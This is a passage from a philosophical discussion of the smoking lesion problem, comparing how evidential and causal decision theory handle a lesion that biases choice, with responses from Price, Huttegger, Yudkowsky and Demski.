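Schwarz responds by working out what a lesion case would look like if the agent didn't know her desires but everyone in it was rational. If the unknown desire made people smoke by bypassing their reasoning, Ahmed could say they hadn't chosen to smoke. So the lesion has to make smoking the rational choice for those who have it, and abstaining has to be permissible for those who don't. Ideally, this would hold even if EDT is the correct theory of rationality and the agent believes she is rational.

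The overwhelming desire described earlier, which makes people prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it, meets these conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that smoking is worth +150 to people with the lesion and +10 to everyone else, with cancer at −100 as before. Half the population have the lesion, and nobody can tell by introspection whether they do. Those with the lesion smoke and the others abstain, so smoking is a certain sign of the lesion. EDT values smoking at 150 − 90 = 60 for people with the lesion and 10 − 90 = −80 for people without it. It values abstaining at −10 for both groups. Everyone therefore does what EDT recommends, which maintains the correlation its recommendations depend on. Yet those who abstain gain nothing by giving up a harmless pleasure, since their risk of cancer is 0.1 whether or not they smoke.

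Ahmed can't say that these people aren't choosing, because the lesion works entirely by giving some of them a strong reason to smoke. The argument from pp. 96–99 doesn't apply either, because it depends on the agent knowing that smoking is the worse news. She doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and for people who have it, smoking is the better news. Ahmed might call the case unrealistic. Schwarz disagrees, noting that many popular psychological theories hold that people act on desires they don't know they have.

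Eells's metatickle is a better answer. If the agent notices herself leaning towards abstaining before she acts, she can infer that she lacks the overwhelming desire and therefore lacks the lesion. Her probability of cancer is then 0.1 whether or not she smokes, and EDT recommends smoking. To block this answer, Schwarz needs an agent who either has no leaning before she decides or can't detect the one she has.

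## Whether an agent can see her own choice as a symptom

The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote, in a passage Huttegger quotes, that whatever we might now choose is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event". On this view, other people can treat an agent's choice as a sign of what happened earlier, and so can she once she has made it, but she can't while she is still choosing. Ahmed rejects this thesis, but another defender of EDT could use it to answer the objection from a biasing lesion.

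The agent either had the lesion or lacked it before she began to deliberate. So if Ramsey is right, the probabilities she uses in deciding satisfy

P(L | S) = P(L | not-S) = P(L)

In the earlier example of a biasing lesion, the agent's probability of having the lesion, based on the statistics, is 0.94 if she smokes and 0.64 if she abstains. On Ramsey's thesis it is 0.9 either way, so EDT recommends smoking. She doesn't need a tickle or any knowledge of how strong her desires are to reach this result, but she does need a reason to set the statistics aside.

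### Price's argument from the agent's reasons

Huw Price offered such a reason in papers of 1986 and 1991, which *Egan and Agents* quotes and criticises. Price's example is Coco, a chocolate lover who gets migraines. A pre-migraine state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, but the chocolate does no harm. Suppose Coco declines some chocolate purely to avoid evidence that he is in this state. That motive explains his choice without reference to the state itself. Most people who decline chocolate don't want any, so he can't infer from the general statistics how common the state is in the much smaller group who, like him, decline to avoid bad news. Price thinks Coco should therefore ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate.

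This is a good argument if Coco has only general statistics, but an agent could have statistics about people who deliberate exactly as she does. In the survey of people who accept EDT, described earlier, about 85 per cent of the abstainers have the lesion, compared with nearly all the smokers. We can suppose that all of those abstainers abstained to avoid the bad news. The agent then knows the figure that Coco lacked, and it still favours abstaining.

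Price considered a correlation that holds whatever the agent's reasons are. He replied that Coco can't accept such a correlation while deliberating, because he has to assume that his decision will "turn as usual on his relevant beliefs and desires". This assumption resembles Eells's premise about how common causes work, but Price makes it a condition of deliberating at all.

The condition seems too strict. A football referee who has read that crowd noise makes referees favour the home side can still deliberate about whether to award a penalty. Her decision depends largely on what she saw, but she has no reason to think the research stops applying to her while she deliberates. An agent with a biasing lesion is in much the same position.

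*Egan and Agents* raises a different problem, using an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths and thinks he probably isn't one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people think he shouldn't press it, since pressing would be strong evidence that he is about to kill himself. That reason depends on treating his choice as evidence about his own character, so he loses it if he ignores the correlation between pressing and being a psychopath, as Price's argument seems to require.

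The paper's own solution is for the agent to keep her real probabilities but not use them when they are known to mislead. In its version of the chocolate case, Coco's probability of being in the pre-migraine state is 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he declines. A migraine has a utility of −100 and chocolate a utility of 1, so under EDT eating has an expected utility of −89 and declining −20. The paper replaces both probabilities with their average, 0.55. The expected utilities become −54 and −55, so Coco eats. This is the intuitive answer, but the paper calls the new probabilities fictive. An agent who adopts them accepts that her choice is evidence of the hidden state but decides not to count it.

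### Whether deliberation rules out the correlation

Price (2011) gives a more general argument in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. He says that an agent who concludes that her choice about smoking is evidence of the gene has made "a mistaken probabilistic inference, not a mistaken decision". EDT uses the probabilities of outcomes given acts as the agent should assess them from her own standpoint. Price takes from Ramsey the view that, from this standpoint, her act is independent of everything except its effects.

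This view rests partly on the idea that deliberation crowds out prediction. While the agent is still making up her mind, no forecast can override her authority over what she will do. If someone told her that an earlier event had settled her choice, she could choose the opposite and prove them wrong. Michael Dummett used this kind of "bilking" argument in discussing whether we could affect the past. Price concludes that a deliberating agent can't take her act to be correlated with anything she could in principle find out beforehand.

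The bilking argument would apply to the smoking case, since a brain scan could reveal the lesion, but it works best against a perfect correlation. An agent who learned that she had a biasing lesion could abstain, as some people with the lesion do, but that doesn't show that people with the lesion abstain as often as people without it. And what she would do after seeing a scan doesn't settle what her choice indicates when she hasn't seen one.

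Price also proposes a test based on an imagined trial in which a random device assigns people to smoke or abstain. Nobody expects those assigned to abstain to have the gene less often, so advocates of CDT and EDT can agree that abstaining would do them no good. Price wants the agent's probabilities to match the ones in this trial. If they do, EDT recommends smoking.

The biasing lesion passes this test easily. If the 1,000 people with desire D are assigned to smoke or abstain by coin toss, about 450 of the 500 smokers will have the lesion, and so will about 450 of the 500 abstainers. But the agent weighs the options herself instead of tossing a coin, and when people choose that way, the lesion affects the result and the correlation returns.

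Price asks whether a correlation could survive deliberation without being causal, and answers that it would then also survive a random choice, since following a random device is a special case of deliberating. This doesn't follow, because a lesion that biases how people weigh pleasure against risk will be correlated with their choices when they weigh the two, but not when they choose by tossing a coin.

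So Price has to choose between two sets of probabilities. The agent should smoke if she uses those from the random trial, but they are the ones a causal theorist would use, and they don't reflect what she knows about people who decide as she does. The statistics about deliberators do reflect this, but she should abstain if she uses them. Price can't defend abstaining by calling the correlation causal, having said that it would "add idiocy to irrationality" to claim that an agent can cause herself to lack the gene.

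### Newcomb's problem on Price's view

The random trial leads Price to different answers in different versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is a seer who would foresee even a choice made by a random device. People assigned to take one box would then find the million far more often than people assigned to take both, so Price recommends taking one box. A more realistic predictor relies on what it has learned about the agent. It would be bad at predicting a coin toss, so Price recommends taking both boxes, just as Price recommends smoking.

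In the case of the seer, the agent's choice is evidence about something already in the box. Price allows this because the contents then count as an effect of the choice. On Price's account, causal claims record which outcomes a deliberating agent should treat as depending on her acts, so CDT also recommends taking one box once we describe the causes correctly. Price would let someone keep the usual meaning of "cause", but would say that CDT then gives bad advice in this case.

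Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, defend this account with an example from Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope doesn't contain a bill. He investigates for months and finds no ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add a charge of two pence for saying "Click!", which turns the story into a Newcomb problem. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying it. If an advocate of CDT replies that a cause can't come after its effect, Price and Liu ask why a rule about time order should determine what it is rational to do. If she defines causes by what it is rational to do, she can't use causes to settle the dispute.

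That is a real challenge to CDT, but it helps little with the lesion case. The "Click!" case is persuasive because the correlation seems to hold however the man comes to say the word. In the lesion case, nobody has found that people made to abstain at random are more likely to have healthy genes.

### Huttegger's account of integrity

Huttegger defends a weaker claim than Ramsey's thesis, one that leaves open whether a choice can sometimes be evidence of the past for the person making it. An agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her degrees of belief, her utilities and a decision rule that she accepts as the correct standard. Huttegger holds that if an agent sees herself as acting with integrity, and deliberation gives her full information about her own attitudes, her act will be independent of the states it once seemed to indicate, so EDT and CDT will agree.

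Huttegger applies this to Newcomb's problem, but it also applies directly to the lesion. Someone who believes in a non-screening lesion thinks that something besides her beliefs, desires and accepted rule affects what she chooses, so she doesn't see herself as acting with integrity. Huttegger describes such an agent as "of two minds", because one part of her follows a decision theory she can inspect while hidden factors influence her final choice. She is partly an agent and partly an observer of herself. Huttegger accepts that it can be rational to believe in such hidden influences, and that EDT and CDT may then disagree.

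EDT's recommendation depends on how the agent sees herself. If a lesion biases her choices but she is sure that she acts with integrity, EDT will recommend smoking. The disagreement arises only when she learns about the bias, and it also depends on how much of the correlation remains after she has deliberated. With the stakes used earlier, EDT recommends abstaining only if smoking raises her probability of cancer by more than 0.1. With the biasing lesion in the first example, the increase is about 0.24, so deliberation would have to remove more than half of this effect to change the recommendation.

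This describes the case more accurately than the claim that a biased decision is no choice at all. Huttegger can say that the agent chooses but has imperfect control over her choice, as the example stipulates. EDT would have given no bad advice if the lesion's output weren't a choice, but if the output is a choice made without integrity, the advice is still bad, and Huttegger has identified the conditions under which EDT gives it.

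Huttegger points out that an agent who follows CDT can lack integrity too. She also believes that hidden factors influence her choices, so she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons". That is a problem for her as an agent, but not obviously for CDT. Under CDT she should still smoke, and she can try to.

### Yudkowsky's decision computations

Most of these responses try to bring EDT closer to CDT. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), instead proposes a third theory, intended to get the lesion right and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky's version of the lesion uses chewing gum. Most people who chew gum have a gene that makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. The gene also makes people chew gum, which gives some protection. The death rates are:

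| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the death rate in both groups. But suppose that 90 per cent of chewers and 10 per cent of non-chewers have the gene. About 81 per cent of chewers then die, compared with about 20 per cent of non-chewers. An agent who looked only at these totals would refuse something that protects her. Following the naive evidential advice therefore harms her more than in the smoking case, where she only gives up a pleasure.

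The tickle defence could avoid this mistake, but Yudkowsky complains that it also leads to taking both boxes, and people who do that predictably leave with less money.

Timeless decision theory treats the agent as carrying out a computation that turns her beliefs and preferences into a decision. The same computation can occur in more than one place, as when two calculators work out the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who supposes that one correctly shows 42 must suppose that the other does too. For each possible decision, the agent supposes that her computation produces it and works out what would follow wherever that computation matters. She then chooses the decision with the best expected results.

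In Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees her choice by working out what her computation will produce. If she supposes that it produces "take one box", she must also suppose that the predictor reached that answer and put the million in the box. Whether she has the gene doesn't depend on a prediction of her choice. Supposing that her computation produces "chew" changes whether she chews, and therefore her risk of an abscess, but not whether she has the gene, so the theory recommends chewing.

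In Yudkowsky's treatment of the harder case, the gene influences which computation a person carries out. An onlooker who sees someone chewing can then infer that she probably has the gene. But the agent herself asks what would happen if her computation produced one decision or another, and neither decision would change whether she has the gene, so she should still chew.

This is easy to accept if she knows exactly which computation she is carrying out. She already knows whatever her computation reveals about the gene, and the gene can't change what a given computation produces, because that is a matter of logic. It is harder to accept if people with the gene carry out one computation, people without it carry out another, and she can't tell which is hers. Learning that her computation produces "chew" would then be evidence about which one it is. The theory can still recommend chewing if it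 ignores that evidence, but CDT handles the case the same way, so an evidentialist can't adopt this answer without giving up EDT.

A biasing lesion also shows how much the details of Newcomb's problem matter. Suppose the predictor only tests the agent for a gene that makes people more likely to take one box, and never models her reasoning. Then nothing in the predictor corresponds to her computation, so timeless decision theory would presumably recommend taking both boxes.

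### Agents who cannot inspect their own utilities

In the post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky assumes that the agent takes the starting conditions of her computation as given, including her utility function, which specifies how much she values each outcome. If this function gives smoking positive value and only the gene causes that, she already knows she has the gene. This is another form of Eells's tickle. Timeless decision theory, as Yudkowsky formulated it, doesn't cover an agent who can't observe her own utility function.

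One reply is that a gene might only strengthen a desire that everybody has. The agent could then know exactly how much she values smoking without knowing whether the gene is responsible. Suppose half of people have the gene, and 60 per cent of those with it value smoking at 12, compared with 40 per cent of those without it. Someone who finds that she values smoking at 12 has a 60 per cent chance of having the gene.

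But that uncertainty doesn't make smoking bad news. If everyone who values smoking at 12 and shares her beliefs decides in the same way, her chance of having the gene is 60 per cent whether she smokes or abstains. The reply succeeds only if she can't tell how strong her desire is, or if the gene also affects what people with equally strong desires decide.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of artificial agents, tried to make the first possibility precise in the 2017 post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. Demski's agents all reason the same way but have different utility functions, which they can't inspect. Those who love smoking face a serious harm whether or not they smoke. Smoking is therefore a sign of the harm but doesn't cause it.

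The main objection is that an agent can hardly calculate with a utility function without learning something about it. Schwarz's revised lesion, which has the same structure, illustrates this. EDT valued smoking at 60 for people with the lesion and −80 for people without it, so an agent who can see the result of her own calculation knows which group she is in. If she sees 60, her probability of cancer is 0.9 whatever she does, so smoking is worth 60 and abstaining −90. If she sees −80, her probability of cancer is 0.1, and when she recalculates, smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −10. Everyone now smokes, so smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion or of cancer.

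To prevent this, the example has to hide both the utility function and the results of the calculation from the agent, while still letting those results determine what she does. A programmer could build a machine like that. In a follow-up post, Demski asks whether such ignorance would ever arise naturally. It might in people, who often misjudge what they want. But even a convincing example of this kind would concern hidden desires, whereas the biasing lesion works on an agent who knows exactly what she wants.
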